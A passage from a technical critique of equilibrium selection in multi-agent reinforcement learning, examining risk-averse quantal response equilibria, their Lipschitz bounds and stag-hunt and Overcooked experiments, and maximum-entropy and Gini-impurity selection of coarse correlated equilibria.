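Gonzales and colleagues use a simple game to show that Nash equilibria are unstable. Both players earn 1 if both choose A, b if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Standard selection rules pick (A, A) when b is below 1 and (B, B) when it is above, so the strategies jump at b = 1. They conclude that the jump happens because there are multiple equilibria, not because of a particular rule. But a rule that always picks (A, A) would not jump in this game. Even under the standard rules, each player's value is the larger of 1 and b, which is Lipschitz in b. The giving game is stronger evidence because its value jumps even though there is only one equilibrium on each side of the jump.

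For the RQE, they state a Lipschitz bound of C/μ, where C is a constant. With entropy noise and KL penalties, μ = 1/λ + τ², so fixed risk aversion would keep the bound finite at any precision λ. This bound cannot be right in general. In the giving game, the other player's choice adds the same amount to a player's payoff from either action, so risk aversion doesn't affect whether to give. Players still give with probability 1/(1 + e^(λc)), and the sensitivity grows without limit as λ rises.

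The RQE can also fail to be unique, as in the game where matching yields a payoff of 1, with λ = 20 and τ = 10. If both players almost always choose A, the adversary lowers the probability of A only to 0.99995, so choosing A remains nearly optimal and the strategies form an RQE. By symmetry, there is another RQE in which both almost always choose B. The general conclusion that a suitable RQE is Lipschitz still holds, because it also follows from Zhang and Mazumdar's theorem, which requires a stricter combination of penalty and noise.

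### Stag hunts and onion soup

Gonzales and colleagues compared RQRE-OVI with NQOVI and with a risk-neutral version, QRE-OVI, in two games. The first places the stag hunt on a 9-by-9 grid, with payoffs of 4 each for stag and 2 each for hare. The second is *Overcooked*, where two agents cook and deliver onion soup in a cramped kitchen. Each delivery earns the team 20, and agents also receive rewards for intermediate steps. (In describing the experiments, the paper treats a smaller τ as more risk-averse, the reverse of its own formulas. The results fit that reading, since agents with a large τ behaved more like the risk-neutral ones.)

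In the stag hunt, the less risk-averse agents learned to hunt stag together and reached team returns near 60, while the more risk-averse agents settled on hare, with returns of about 20. Gonzales and colleagues then made one partner take a fixed action some of the time and ran 200 tests at each noise level. The hare hunters kept most of their return, but the stag hunters' returns fell sharply. However, a team that starts at 60 can lose two thirds of its return and still match one that starts at 20, so the share of its return a team keeps is a poor measure of which policy is better.

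The *Overcooked* results are more favourable, because moderate risk aversion reduced returns only slightly there. When agents played with their training partners, RQRE-OVI and QRE-OVI reached similar returns, while NQOVI learned more slowly and ended lower. When the partner deviated 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return, while NQOVI, QRE-OVI and the less risk-averse agents kept less than 40%. When paired with NQOVI agents they had not trained with, moderately risk-averse agents earned about two to three times as much as their partners. Since deliveries reward the whole team, this difference presumably comes from rewards for intermediate steps, so it does not show that the pair cooked more soup.

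QRE-OVI did about as well as NQOVI with unfamiliar partners. Gonzales and colleagues conclude that risk aversion, more than bounded rationality, drives the advantage. The experiments change the partner's behaviour but not the payoffs, so they support the case for cautious agents without testing whether smooth equilibria prevent jumps.

### What smoothness costs

An RQE is not an exact equilibrium of the original game, and under the conditions that guarantee uniqueness it may be far from one. Take entropy noise and reverse KL penalties, and let R be the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. The noise term can cost a player up to (log m)/λ, and the adversary can distort the comparison between two strategies by up to τR²/8. The equilibrium gap is therefore at most

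(log m)/λ + τR²/8.

A higher λ and a lower τ both tighten this bound, but if the two players are alike, the uniqueness condition requires λ < 4τ. For two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the best compromise is λ ≈ 4.7 and τ ≈ 1.2, which gives a bound of about 0.29. The actual gap can be much smaller, but no parameters that meet the condition give a smaller bound by the same argument. Some limit of this kind is to be expected, because if an RQE could be as close as desired to a Nash equilibrium in every game and still be quick to compute, it would give a fast algorithm for a PPAD-complete problem.

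Gonzales and colleagues argue that an exact equilibrium has little value when an algorithm estimates the payoffs, because the estimates always contain errors and a Nash solver may return a different policy after each small change. This is a good reason to accept an approximate equilibrium, but not necessarily one as approximate as the RQE. If every payoff is accurate to within 0.01, an exact CCE of the estimated table has a gap of at most 0.02 in the true game. The RQE's guarantee is comparable only when the estimates are off by about 15% of the payoff range. The RQE's stronger advantages are that players need no mediator or selection rule and that learning can reach a stationary policy.

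The designer also has to choose λ and τ. Zhang and Mazumdar point out that this is easier than changing the game, because a designer usually controls the agents but not their environment. The right values depend on the units of the payoffs, since multiplying all payoffs by 10 has the same effect on a logit QRE as multiplying the precision by 10.

### Choosing the most random CCE

Another option is to keep the CCE as the solution concept and select the one with the highest entropy. *Maximum Entropy Correlated Equilibria* (Ortiz, Schapire and Kakade, 2007) studies the correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy and gives two gradient-based algorithms that converge to it. This equilibrium is unique because the correlated equilibria form a convex set and an equal mixture of two different distributions has more entropy than the two have on average. The same argument shows that the maximum-entropy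 CCE is unique.

Maximising entropy can be slow in large games. As *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, Marris and colleagues therefore proposed in 2021 to maximise the Gini impurity instead,

1 − Σ σ(a)²,

where the sum runs over all cells of the payoff table. This selects the CCE closest to the uniform distribution, and a standard quadratic program can find it. The selection also stays the same if someone rescales a player's payoffs or adds a constant to them, according to *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022).

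Neither rule makes the value of an exact CCE continuous. When giving does not change the giver's payoff, both select the uniform distribution, which has a value of 1/2, but any loss from giving lowers the value to 0 and any gain raises it to about 1. Ortiz and colleagues note that their formula for the solution, which gives every cell a positive probability, may fail for exact equilibria and holds more generally if players are allowed to gain a small amount by deviating.

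That slack also restores continuity. For a fixed η > 0, the set of η-approximate CCEs changes continuously with the payoffs, and each rule picks a single point that maximises a continuous function over this set. The selected plan is therefore continuous, and so is every player's value, which is more than the rule that maximises the total payoff can guarantee. In the giving game with η = 0.001, both rules choose to give with these probabilities:

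| Cost of giving | Probability of giving | Value for each player |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.9 | 0.909 |
| −0.002 | 0.5 | 0.501 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.499 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.099 |

Just above a cost of 0.002, the value falls about 250 times as fast as the cost rises, and a smaller η makes the fall steeper. But with slack, the designer can choose any gap η, however small, and the plan remains continuous in every game. Slack with an entropy or Gini rule therefore suits a central solver that needs an approximate CCE better than the RQE does. It still needs a mediator, and continuity alone does not make value iteration a contraction.

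Randomness can also lower the players' payoffs. In Chicken, the drivers crash about 15% of the time under the exact CCE with the highest Gini impurity, and each gets an expected payoff of 4.24. The best symmetric CCE gives them 5.25 each, and even the mixed Nash equilibrium gives 4.67.

For Markov games, *Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* defines a unique entropy-based equilibrium and computes it with a procedure similar to value iteration. The equilibrium is meant to predict how agents will act with the smallest worst-case error. But uniqueness does not guarantee that the solution is continuous in the payoffs, as the giving game shows.
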